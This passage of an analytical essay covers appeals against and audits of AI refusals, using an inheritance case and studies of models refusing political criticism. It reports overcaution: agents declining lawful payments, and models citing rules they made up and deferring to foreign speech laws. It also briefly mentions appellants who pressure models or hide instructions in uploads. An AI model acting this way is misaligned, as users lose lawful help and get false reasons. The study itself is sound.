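The two approaches differ only in the middle group. Deciding afresh overturns about 12 correct refusals there, while correcting only clear errors leaves about 28 wrong ones in place. Correcting only clear errors is therefore better only if wrongly overturning a refusal does more than 28/12, or about 2.3, times as much harm as wrongly upholding one. That may be true of a payment to an heir who will spend the money at once, but it is very unlikely for a draft letter that the executor can still correct.

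### What a "manifest" threshold would change

The threshold for refusing is separate from how much the reviewer defers to a refusal. If the agent may refuse only when the conflict with a fundamental value is manifest, as treaties require of courts, it should not refuse in doubtful cases. But if the reviewer may correct only clear errors, a refusal in a doubtful case will stand. A scheme that adopts both rules can therefore easily cancel the effect of the threshold.

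Suppose lawyers in B are evenly split on whether the double share offends public policy:

| When the agent may refuse | Reviewer decides afresh | Reviewer corrects clear errors only |
|---|---|---|
| Any conflict with equal treatment | The refusal stands | The refusal stands |
| Only a manifest conflict | The refusal probably falls | The refusal probably stands |

In the bottom right cell, the reviewer may doubt that the conflict is manifest but cannot call the agent's view clearly wrong. A review scheme should therefore use the manifest threshold and have the reviewer decide afresh whether the agent met it. To save money, the reviewer can defer to the agent on minor matters, such as how it worded its statement.

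The threshold also protects an agent that follows instructions in a doubtful case. If the agent had prepared the unequal payments while B's lawyers disagreed, the daughters could not say that it should have refused. They could still ask a court in B for equal shares.

### The estate under each standard

In the first version of the case below, the father spent his last decades in B, and his daughters live there and object to the unequal shares. In the second, the daughters consent. In the third, they object, but the whole family lives in A and only the bank account is in B. Under every standard except the last, the reviewer decides afresh and requires a manifest conflict. Under the last standard, the reviewer has only the model's view to apply.

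| Standard | Daughters in B object | Daughters consent | Only the account is in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's law, with its public policy exception | Stands if B's courts would reject the double share | Falls | Probably falls |
| Human rights law | Probably stands | Probably falls | Probably stands |
| OpenAI's specification | Probably falls | Falls | Probably falls |
| The model's own judgment | Stands | Depends on the model | Probably stands |

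Consent matters because adult heirs can generally give away what they inherit. If both daughters accept 225,000 euros, the executor is carrying out a family agreement, and the agent no longer has anyone to protect. The reviewer should check that each daughter knew she might be giving up 75,000 euros and that nobody pressured her. A message from their brother saying everyone agrees is not enough. If the standard is the model's own judgment, the result depends on whether the model treats consent as a free choice or as a sign of family pressure, which the heirs cannot know in advance.

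If only one daughter consents and B's courts would reject the double share, her agreement should not reduce her sister's share. The son would get 375,000 euros, the daughter who consented 225,000 and her sister 300,000. An agent that can only refuse or prepare the original payments would be wrong whichever it did.

The standards differ most when only the account is in B. A court in B would probably find the connection to B too weak to justify imposing its own principles, and a court in A would apply A's statute. The refusal would then withhold from the son 150,000 euros that the courts of both countries would let him have. A reviewer applying human rights law could still uphold the refusal, because the daughters' right to equal treatment doesn't depend on where their father kept his money.

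The daughters have a fair complaint, since the agent may be the only participant that objects to their smaller shares. But upholding its refusal would not bring them closer to 300,000 euros each, because the executor could prepare the payments by hand the same afternoon and no court would stop them. For a disputed inheritance rule, the reviewer should therefore follow B's law and overturn the refusal. If A's statute instead treated one of the heirs as another's property, the reviewer should uphold the refusal wherever the family lived.

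## Hearing an appeal and putting a wrong refusal right

The son in the inheritance case wants his 450,000 euros and thinks the agent was wrong to decline. Five kinds of reviewer could hear his complaint, and the cheapest are the least independent. The times and costs below are rough estimates.

| Reviewer | Independence | Time | Cost per appeal | Power to put things right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, asked again | None | Seconds | Almost nothing | Can do the task at once |
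| A second model | Some, if another developer trained it | Minutes | Cents | Can do the task if the operator allows it |
| The operator's staff | Independent of the developer, but not of the paying customer | Hours or days | Staff time | Can do the task by hand, change the instructions or switch models |
| The developer's staff | Low, since they judge their own product | Days or weeks | Staff time | Can change the filter or retrain the model |
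| An outside body | High, depending on who funds it | Weeks or months | A fee, plus staff time | Can usually only recommend |

Asking the same model again is hardly a review. If the model's objection is firm, the same prompt and context will predictably produce the same answer, as an engineer argues in tianpan.co's *The Contestability Gap*. If the objection isn't firm, the outcome depends on chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, whose work *Silicon Formalism* cites, asked several older models which side should win invented legal disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half the questions, even at a temperature of zero.

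A second model can catch the quirks of the first, but developers train on much the same public text, so two models may well share an objection. The operator's staff can often solve the practical problem the same day, but the executor is their paying customer and the daughters are not. The staff also need the refusal record. The engineer says that without it, confused support staff have to overrule a system without knowing what it decided, so their decision is effectively random.

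Only the developer's staff can fix the model, but they probably know little about inheritance law in A or B. So when a refusal affects someone's money, the operator should look for a quick solution, and an outside person should settle any disagreement between the heirs. The developer should receive the result.

### How GPT-5 compared with 61 judges

In *Silicon Formalism*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-5 a choice-of-law case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann. In the case, a woman was badly hurt in a car her friend was driving. A court had assessed damages of $750,000 for her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life. She would get all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000.

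The judges had to decide which state's law applied. Half the versions placed the court in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The others placed it in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both people had lived. They also varied where the accident happened and made either the woman or the driver more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer. This gave eight versions, and Posner and Saran ran each one 25 times.

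| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| The 61 judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

GPT-4.1's results are a reason for caution about using a model as a reviewer. It followed the law every time in South Dakota and never in Wyoming, apparently because it always applied the law of the shared home state. Because the error was consistent, replaying its answers would not have exposed it.

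The judges' 52% is not as bad as it looks. They chose the capped Kansas law in 31% of cases, although it was the legally correct choice in 46%. Many of them may have thought it unjust to cut a disfigured woman's compensation by two thirds. Posner and Saran also doubt that every departure was an error, because South Dakota's test gives judges some discretion.

The experiment tested whether decision-makers find the law that the rules point to, but not whether they know when to reject it, which is the whole difficulty of the public policy exception. GPT-5's perfect score therefore supports using a model to check that A's law governs the estate. It is little evidence of whether a model can tell a merely unequal inheritance rule from an intolerable one, because a model that always follows the rules might never find a law repugnant.

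GPT-5 also received a full file, including findings of fact and a legal memorandum for each side. The son's complaint might be three angry sentences. An AI reviewer would have to gather the rest or have someone gather it, and the daughters' side would be the easiest part to miss.

Newer models have since outscored both top scorers, so a lack of legal skill is unlikely to be what holds AI reviewers back. A sensible approach is for a model from another developer to set out which law applies and what each heir gets, and for a person to decide whether the result is acceptable.

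### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users appeal

A user can press a thumbs-down button to tell the developer that they disliked an answer. This feedback may improve a later model, but the user gets no decision and the refusal stands.

Both companies also hear appeals, but against decisions other than refusals. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, its page on content moderation, lists the measures it can take against users who break its rules: closing or limiting accounts, issuing warnings, stopping people from sharing content, blocking search results, restricting custom versions of ChatGPT (called GPTs) and removing forum posts. Users can appeal these measures through a form, and OpenAI reverses the measure if the appeal succeeds. The list does not include a model's refusal to do a task.

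Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* offers a form for banned users, a review for organisations that Anthropic has put on hold, and an email address for people who think they received a warning by mistake. It offers no way to contest a single refusal. An executor whose AI agent declines three payments, for example, still has an account in good standing and so can't use any of these routes.

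In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts and received 398,000 appeals, about one for every 29 bans. It overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11% of the appeals succeeded. A company can evidently handle appeals on a large scale, although Anthropic warns that its replies are currently slower than usual.

OpenAI also hears appeals about individual items. According to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*, the owner of a GPT can contest the restriction and gets the outcome by email. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* page sets a target of 10 business days for reports, appeals and complaints in Britain. A similar form for refusals would need little new infrastructure but many more reviewers.

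### Whether the Digital Services Act covers a refusal

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to a ready-made appeal system. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a user's content or account must give reasons and tell the user where to complain. Article 20 requires an internal complaints system and bans deciding complaints solely by automated means, a ban cited in a question in the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026). Article 21 adds certified outside bodies that review the platform's decision, normally free for the user.

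These rules fit a deleted post or a closed account much better than a refusal to write something. The estate software is not an online platform, because it doesn't spread its users' content to the public.

ChatGPT is a harder case. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 because of its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). From January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks of that service, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The status of the ordinary chat function remains open, but Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to include it in the risk assessment as a related system.

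Even that would not give the son an appeal. A risk assessment could examine whether ChatGPT refuses too many lawful requests, but it would not determine whether a particular refusal was wrong. The outside bodies are open to users of online platforms, according to the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission designated in the same month, as platforms.

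Anthropic reads the law in a similar way. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some features of Claude.ai as covered, and describes the protections trained into Anthropic's models as applying to parts of the service outside the Act. Article 17 was written for removed posts and closed accounts. A lawyer could argue that it also covers refusals, because a refusal suspends part of the service in response to what the user typed, but that would stretch the rule too far for it to be a sound basis for a review scheme.

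### Human review under the GDPR and the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can generally ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a bank relies heavily on the score.

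Article 22 applies based on a decision's effect, so it can cover decisions made by a chatbot. Suppose a public office uses an AI agent to process housing benefit applications, and the agent declines one because it objects to the marriage law that recognizes the applicant as a spouse. If no official looks at the file, the applicant very probably has a right to human review.

The inheritance case is much weaker. The executor can still prepare the payments by hand, so the agent has not decided what anyone receives. The son could use the SCHUFA argument if a law firm acting as executor did not distribute the money simply because the agent had refused. He would make the argument to the firm, which decides how to use the heirs' data, rather than to the developer.

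Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when someone makes a decision about them based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever used the system must explain its role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

The right in Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment moved the rules for classifying the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and Article 86 covers only systems on that list. Someone could argue that the right already applies because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but 2 December 2027 is the safer date to plan for. The estate software probably won't count as high-risk even then. Where the article does apply, it entitles people to an explanation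 but not a new decision, so the heirs would still need somewhere to appeal.

### The record of the outside dispute bodies

The dispute settlement bodies set up under the DSA offer the best evidence of how outside appeals against automated decisions work in practice. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that nine are certified. One of the largest, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). More than 19,600 seemed eligible. In nearly 5,000 of the cases it decided, the centre could inspect the content, and it overturned the platform's decision in 74% of those.

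Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports an overturn rate of 59% and an average decision time of 65 days for the year to March 2026. In 72% of decisions, the centre found for the user by default because the platform didn't send it the content. The problem was worst for suspended accounts, where the centre could examine the evidence in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes.

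Complainants who win by default often gain little, because the decisions are not binding. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases. But Eder and colleagues, two of whom work at User Rights, report that complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms.

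People mostly appeal when they expect to win, so high reversal rates don't prove that platforms are usually wrong. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally. The cases that reach an outside body are an even more selective sample.

An obvious worry is that an appeals body will favour the companies that fund it. Platforms pay for the procedure, and the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* notes that Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded. The results don't suggest that this made the centre lenient towards Meta. When it could inspect content that Facebook had removed, it overturned 55% of the decisions, compared with 49%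 for TikTok.

A scheme for AI refusals should copy the outside reviewer but fix two weaknesses. The operator should agree by contract to carry out the reviewer's decisions, at least up to a stated cost. A missing record should not automatically decide the appeal when other people have something to lose. If the son won by default because the developer failed to send its logs, each daughter would lose 75,000 euros.

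### Five thousand appeals a day

An appeal system for a popular chatbot would be far larger than any of these bodies. All the inputs in this calculation are assumptions:

- 100 million requests a day
- 0.5% refused, which makes 500,000 refusals
- 1% of refusals appealed, which makes 5,000 appeals
- 10 minutes for each appeal, which makes 50,000 minutes, or about 833 hours
- 8 hours of reviewing per person per day, which makes about 104 full-time reviewers

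Appeals Centre Europe's 43,000 disputes in a year would arrive in under nine days.

A staff of 104 would be enough only if everyone worked every day of the year. If each person works 220 days, the company needs about 173. The appeal rate affects staffing even more. If users appealed refusals as often as Anthropic's users appeal bans, about 3.5% of the time, there would be 17,500 appeals a day, and the company would need about 365 reviewers working each day. That may overstate the demand, since most people will rephrase a refused request before they fill in an appeal form, and a banned user doesn't have that option.

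A company with 100 million requests a day can afford 173 reviewers. But while ten minutes is plenty for an appeal over a refused request for a joke, it is too short to read an estate file, check two countries' laws and hear three heirs. If each appeal took two hours, the 5,000 appeals would need 1,250 reviewers a day.

Triage makes the workload manageable. Software can use the log to identify appeals caused by filters, operator restrictions or missing access, and send them to whoever can fix the cause. It can also have a second model review a refusal when the task affects only the user. Suppose this handles 3,000 of the 5,000 appeals, while a person spends ten minutes on each of 1,900 others and two hours on each of the 100 serious ones. Reviewers also spend ten minutes on each of 150 cases drawn at random from the 3,000, to check the sorting. This takes about 542 hours, or 68 reviewers a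 day, which is fewer than before even though the serious appeals get twelve times as long.

Sorting can also go wrong, since software may classify a request for "a letter to my sister about Dad's money" as trivial when it concerns half an estate. The form should therefore ask whether money, a legal position or a deadline is at stake, and a user who disagrees with the sorting should be able to reach a person. Some people will tick every box to jump the queue, but a reviewer can spot most of them in a minute, and losing that time does much less harm than missing an urgent case.

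Software should have more freedom to grant appeals than to reject them. If a second model finds that a refused poem is harmless, the user can have the poem at once. If it agrees with the refusal, a person should confirm the refusal before the appeal is rejected, in line with the DSA's ban on fully automated complaint decisions. Those confirmations have to fit within the 1,900 short reviews in the estimate above. The rule doesn't work for the estate, because granting the son's appeal takes money from his sisters, so a person has to decide either way.

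### People who never learn that there was a decision

A review scheme has to set out in advance what people can contest, who can contest it, who is accountable for the decision and what kind of review follows. Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, take this list from earlier work by Lyons and colleagues. They also cite Marco Almada's definition of a contestable system, under which third parties as well as users can ask for human intervention.

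Third parties matter most in cases of wrongful compliance, where the user has no reason to appeal.

For comparison, Appeals Centre Europe hears complaints about content that social media platforms left up as well as content they took down. Complaints about content left up made up 39% of eligible disputes in the year to March 2026. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 63% of those it could examine, compared with 52% for removed content. If only people whose posts were removed could appeal, the centre would have missed many of the errors it found.

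But a hateful post is public, so the people it attacks and the groups that support them can see it, whereas nobody outside the estate can see the payments. A right to appeal is therefore no use to the daughters unless someone notifies them. When a payment depends on a foreign law, the operator can have the agent send every heir a short message before the money moves, stating which law it used, what each heir receives and how to object. The simplest trigger is probably a case where the law gives people different shares because of sex, religion or birth. The agent only has to notice the difference and tell the people it affects, even if it doesn't find the law repugnant.

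Notifying the heirs reveals family finances, and a bitter relative could object just to cause delay. The operator can limit both problems by sending each heir only the shares and the legal basis, and by allowing 14 days for objections. After that, the executor can go ahead unless an objector has raised a real dispute about the law or the facts.

Organisations could appeal on behalf of people who cannot do so themselves, such as a child heir or someone who fears their family. They should need consent from that person or a guardian, because an equality group should not read a stranger's inheritance file without permission. An audit would be a better way for such a group to find patterns across many estates.

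Hirsbrunner and colleagues also argue that the operator should have to justify the decision, rather than the person contesting it. That is fair when a user is in dispute with a company, but a dispute between heirs needs a safeguard. The daughters should be able to defend the refusal themselves, because otherwise they could lose without being heard if the operator makes little effort to defend it.

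### What helps once the deadline has passed

The obvious remedy for a wrong refusal is to do the task. This is enough when the task is a letter that can be sent late, but it is often useless once a legal deadline has passed. German law, for example, normally gives an heir six weeks to renounce an inheritance. If an heir wants to avoid a father's debts and an AI agent refuses to draft the declaration, a successful appeal in week ten comes too late.

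The best remedy is therefore an early one. An agent that refuses a task with a deadline should state the deadline and pass the file to a person the same day. The review also needs a time limit, because Appeals Centre Europe's average of 65 days would exceed the six weeks.

If the deadline has passed, the operator can give the user a signed statement of when the user asked, when the agent refused and why the reviewer found the refusal wrong. Courts and tax offices can sometimes extend a deadline or forgive a delay that was not the person's fault, and the statement would support a request for this. They may still answer that the person should not have relied on software.

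Money can make up for some of the remaining harm. If the son waits 65 days for 450,000 euros and could have earned 3% interest a year on it, he loses about 2,400 euros. A scheme could pay losses of this size without a lawsuit, up to a published limit. It could hardly promise to cover a lost inheritance, and an operator that faced unlimited claims for refusing would probably tell its agent never to refuse.

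Wrongful compliance needs a different remedy because the brother already has the money and the reviewer can't take it back. But the operator can tell the daughters promptly, give them the record and pay for a first consultation with a lawyer, which may be decisive if he is about to spend the money.

### An appeal is not another attempt to persuade the model

Users already appeal refusals informally by arguing with the model. They rephrase the request, claim to be lawyers, threaten to cancel or try again. Sometimes this corrects a misunderstanding, but it also rewards persistence and skill, and people with bad intentions use the same methods. If the agent gives in after the executor's fifth message, nobody can tell whether that message contained a better argument.

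An appeal should therefore take place outside the conversation. The reviewer starts from the operator's stored copy of the original request, and the appellant submits any new evidence separately so that someone can check it.

If a model helps with the review, the operator can test whether pressure affects it by running the appeal twice, once with the appellant's full message and once with only the documents and a neutral summary of the arguments. If the results differ, the tone of the message probably had an effect, and a person should take over. In *Silicon Formalism*, none of the eight models favoured the more sympathetic party, which is mildly encouraging. But the sympathetic details were facts in a court file. Nobody pleaded with the models or hid an instruction to them in an uploaded document, as a determined appellant could.

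Users must also be able to appeal safely. Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break its rules, and for API customers it links warnings to the amount of such behaviour across the whole account. OpenAI says that misuse of its complaints process may lead to action. Both policies are reasonable responses to abuse, but an executor who submits a refused file for review should not move closer to a ban by doing so. The operator should therefore mark the request as an appeal and not count it as a suspected violation.

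### Switching to another model

Most people will probably respond to a refusal by trying another chatbot. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) studies this choice with data from LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. Proprietary models gave better answers than open-source ones but refused more often. Their stricter policies let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that forcing all models to follow one moderation policy could strengthen the proprietary companies.

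So it's useful that models differ. A user who needs a satirical poem is better off switching to another model than making any appeal, because switching takes a minute and costs little or nothing.

Trying other models works badly for the estate. Suppose five unrelated models would each refuse the payments 60% of the time. An executor who tries all five has a 92% chance that at least one prepares them (1 − 0.6⁵). This helps if the refusal was wrong, but if it was right, the daughters will probably lose its protection within about ten minutes. If only one model prepares the payments, that also doesn't show that the other four were wrong to refuse.

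Switching is also open only to the person who chose the tool. The son can't switch the executor's software, an employee may have to use the agent that the company bought, and an applicant can't pick the model that a public office uses. When a user does switch, no one rules on the refusal, so the developer may see that it lost a customer without learning that the refusal was wrong. An operator can reasonably point to other models when it declines a low-stakes task, but it should not give that answer to someone who had no choice of tool.

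### The estate on appeal

Suppose the whole family lives in A and only the bank account is in B. The estate's debts and taxes are settled. The agent has refused, and the software company has sent its statement to the executor and all three heirs. The company contracts with an independent lawyer in B to hear serious appeals.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent refuses, and everyone receives the statement |
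| 12 | The son appeals and asks for payment under A's law |
| 13 | The company secures the record, sorts the appeal as serious and notifies the daughters |
| 15 | The lawyer proposes paying the amounts that nobody disputes |
| 27 | The daughters' time to reply ends |
| 34 | The lawyer decides |
| 48 | The agent prepares the remaining payment, unless a court has stepped in |

On day 13 the log shows no filter block and no restriction from the company. The replay produces 12 refusals in 20 runs, so running the task again would not settle the appeal. A model from another developer confirms that B's choice-of-law rules point to A's statute and that the statute is still in force.

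The lawyer's proposal on day 15 removes most of the harm. Whichever rule applies, the son gets at least 300,000 euros and each daughter at least 225,000. The executor can pay out these 750,000 euros immediately and keep only the disputed 150,000 in the account. The agent could have suggested this on the first day instead of declining all three payments.

The older daughter replies that the rule is degrading and that her father never agreed with it. The younger one adds that he owned a flat in B, which might tie the case more closely to that country. The lawyer asks for documents, which show that he had sold the flat nine years earlier and never lived in it.

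The lawyer decides from scratch whether the conflict with B's basic principles is manifest. The double share conflicts with equal treatment, but the family has almost no connection with B, and the lawyer finds that B's courts would very probably apply A's law. The lawyer therefore concludes in a two-page written decision that the refusal was wrong, answers both daughters' arguments and explains that the decision binds only the software company. The decision does not settle who owns the money.

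The daughters have 14 days before the last payment to ask a court in B to freeze the 150,000 euros. If they don't, the agent prepares the payment and the son has his full share seven weeks after the refusal. The lawyer costs the company 1,000 euros, assuming five hours of work at 200 euros an hour.

If the daughters had lived in B and their father had spent his last decades there, the lawyer might well have upheld the refusal. The executor could still have paid the undisputed 750,000 euros, but the family would have needed an agreement or a judge to settle the rest, because a reviewer of software has no power to award the daughters 300,000 euros each.

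## Testing refusals from outside

The son could appeal because he received a statement and knew what he had lost because of the refusal. Many people affected by a refusal know neither that it happened nor what they lost. In an external audit, a body independent of the developer systematically tests a model's refusals, without relying on anyone to complain.

Suppose 100 executors ask the agent to pay out estates under A's law, and another 100 ask it to do so under the law of country C, which sets the same shares. The agent refuses 34 requests in the first group and 14 in the second. Each executor sees only one answer, and any single refusal may look reasonable, but an auditor who sends all 200 requests sees the gap. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can find and count deleted social media posts, but only the user who made the request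 sees a refusal.

An auditor can also find errors that leave the user satisfied. The auditor can spot silent refusals because they know what they asked for in each request. To look for wrongful compliance, the auditor can write a file that B's courts would clearly reject and see whether the agent prepares the payments anyway.

An audit can't correct an individual decision. If 14% is the correct refusal rate, about 20 of the 34 refusals under A's law were mistakes, but the figures don't show which 20. The auditor's estates are also invented, so there is no real heir to hear from or pay. The son could still use the audit as evidence, since the gap would give a reviewer good reason to run his file again with C's name in place of A's.

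### The Oversight Board's test of political refusals

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examined whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. The Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026 and published the results in July.

The test covered five countries that actively enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). It used four targets in each country: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government as a whole.

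Seven request templates covered three subjects. Two asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and one as a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support the government. The last two asked for violent content, one for an argument justifying violence against the target and one for a limerick depicting it. The Board sent every request to every model five times, for a total of 14,000 requests, and received 13,524 usable answers. The rest failed for technical reasons.

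For flyers and limericks, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive countries and 34% of requests about the restrictive ones. The other requests showed no such gap. The models refused 41% of opinion requests about each group, and they refused requests involving violence 94% of the time for the permissive countries and 92% for the restrictive ones.

The averages hide large differences between models:

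| Model | Refused, permissive countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| All ten models | 14% | 34% |

GPT-5.2 treated the two groups almost equally, but it still refused nearly a quarter of requests for lawful political criticism. A model can therefore pass a test of equal treatment while being wrong equally often about both groups. An audit also has to compare the answers with a standard, and the Board uses international human rights law.

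The scoring seems reliable. People labelled 1,090 answers, and the Board used these to build a separate automatic classifier for each template. A limerick that praised its target counted as a refusal, so the figures include some unstated refusals. The classifiers agreed with human reviewers on 97% of 390 new answers, mislabelling five refusals as compliance and five compliant answers as refusals. If the error rates were the same for every country, correcting for these errors would widen the gap from 20 points to about 21.

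### Rules that nobody could find

Some models justified refusals with general rules that they did not follow for other leaders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and wrote in one refusal that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country." It then produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five flyers against Xi Jinping and wrote in one refusal that it does not attack specific world leaders, but it also produced every flyer against Trump.

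As far as the Board could tell, these rules did not exist. It also warns that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of what caused a refusal. A user who asked only about Erdoğan would have had no reason to doubt the rule, because it sounds neutral and the model stated it confidently. An appeal body that looked only at that user's file could easily have accepted it. The contradiction appears only when someone also requests the other flyers.

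### A Thai law in Brisbane

Other refusals cited foreign law. When the Board asked for a flyer against the King of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro refused on the grounds that it could not produce content that violates *lèse-majesté* laws, which punish insults to a monarch. The Board had sent the request from Australia, where no such law applies. The Board says that people in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia, for example, may get less help with their flyers, although the protest is legal in Brisbane.

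A court in Brisbane would not punish a local flyer under Thai law, because courts do not enforce other countries' criminal law. If someone won damages in Thailand for the insult and tried to collect them in Brisbane, the court could refuse under the public policy exception, which exists to keep foreign rules like this one from taking effect there. In the *Le Monde* case, French courts spent years considering whether enforcing a Spanish award would deter the press too much. A model that refuses to help with the flyer gives effect to the Thai restriction before anyone has considered whether Thai law applies or whether enforcing it would be against local public policy.

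In the inheritance case, the agent refuses to carry out a foreign law that it finds repugnant, whereas refusing the flyer request carries out such a law. A developer therefore can't assume that refusing is the cautious choice when a foreign law is involved.

Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the study, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that the models are somehow reflecting the speech restrictions of repressive regimes, and that this limits free expression for all users. The evidence for the first claim is good. The second is less certain because the Board's flyer request began with "There is a protest in" followed by the name of the country being criticised, and didn't mention Australia. A model normally sees only the text it receives, so it could reasonably have assumed that the user was in Bangkok, where handing out the flyer might lead to prison.

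The opinion answers fit this explanation. When models advised against joining a protest in a restrictive country, 57% of their rationales mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries. Worry about the user's safety is a good reason to add a warning but a poor reason to refuse, since the user probably knows the local dangers better than the model. This worry also explains less about the limericks, because that request did not mention a protest.

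The Board could settle much of this by sending each request twice, once as before and once with a sentence saying that the user lives in Brisbane and the protest is there. If the models still refused the second version, they would be applying another country's speech restrictions to a user who had said they lived in Australia.

### What the Board admits and what it recommends

The Board acknowledges that it used few prompts, all in English, and that its results apply only to the versions it tested. It reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and switched off those services' extra safety filters, so the results do not show what people see in a chatbot app. It did not test whether a user's language or location changes the answer.

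It also can't show what caused the gap. Models may have picked up associations from their training text, developers may have trained them to be cautious, or companies may have deliberately added restrictions. The results for Taiwan suggest that speech laws are only part of the explanation. Taiwan has strong protection for free speech but the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests to criticise Taiwan's leaders and institutions, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive countries. Models may be reacting to political sensitivity in general, which often accompanies restrictive laws.

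The published table on Taiwan also seems to list several results under the wrong model's name. It gives Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of 25%, but the Board says elsewhere that this model never refused a flyer or a limerick. The totals fit if the 25% belongs to DeepSeek-V3.2. This apparent error does not affect the main result, but it shows why auditors should publish enough data for others to check.

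The Board makes five main recommendations to developers:

- Disclose government requests that affect what a model produces, from training to use, and explain how the company responded.
- Publish a policy for government demands that conflict with human rights law.
- Tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure led to a refusal or shaped an answer, and name the country and the restriction.
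- Look for restrictive speech rules that models have learned unintentionally, report them and correct them.
- Give businesses and governments that build on a model standard documents about its safety measures.

The third recommendation would help an appellant most, because it supplies the source of the refusal. It is also the hardest to carry out. A company can report a rule it wrote or a demand it received, but it may not know about a restriction the model absorbed from its training text. In those cases, the fourth recommendation has to be carried out first, and paired tests are a practical way to do that.

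### Following refusals over several months

A single audit can't show when a model's behaviour changed. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same test every two weeks and displays the results on a public website.

The researchers started with 421 topics, most from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects, plus 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched these to 3,121 Wikipedia pages and used a fixed version of each page so that later edits could not affect the results. They then asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page, testing DeepSeek in English and Chinese. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's separate safety filter. Because Wikipedia's tone is neutral, a refusal probably reflects the subject rather than offensive wording.

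GPT-5 refused 1.2% of pages, DeepSeek 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, and GPT-4.1 3.9%. OpenAI's filter flagged 2.4%, mostly for violence, including a page describing the car crash in which Joe Biden's first wife and daughter died. DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages on the sensitive Chinese topics, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

Two changes stood out in the summer of 2025, and OpenAI had announced neither. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not. In the first week of September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon after. The Texas legislature was passing a bill against abortion pills that week, but Dai and colleagues stress that they can only speculate about a connection.

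These jumps involve very few pages. Dai and colleagues collected at most ten pages for each topic, so the rise on Israel amounts to four pages or fewer, and the rise on abortion in GPT-5 to two. They therefore checked the abortion result by sending GPT-4.1 several pages another 100 times each:

| Page | Explicit refusals in 100 runs |
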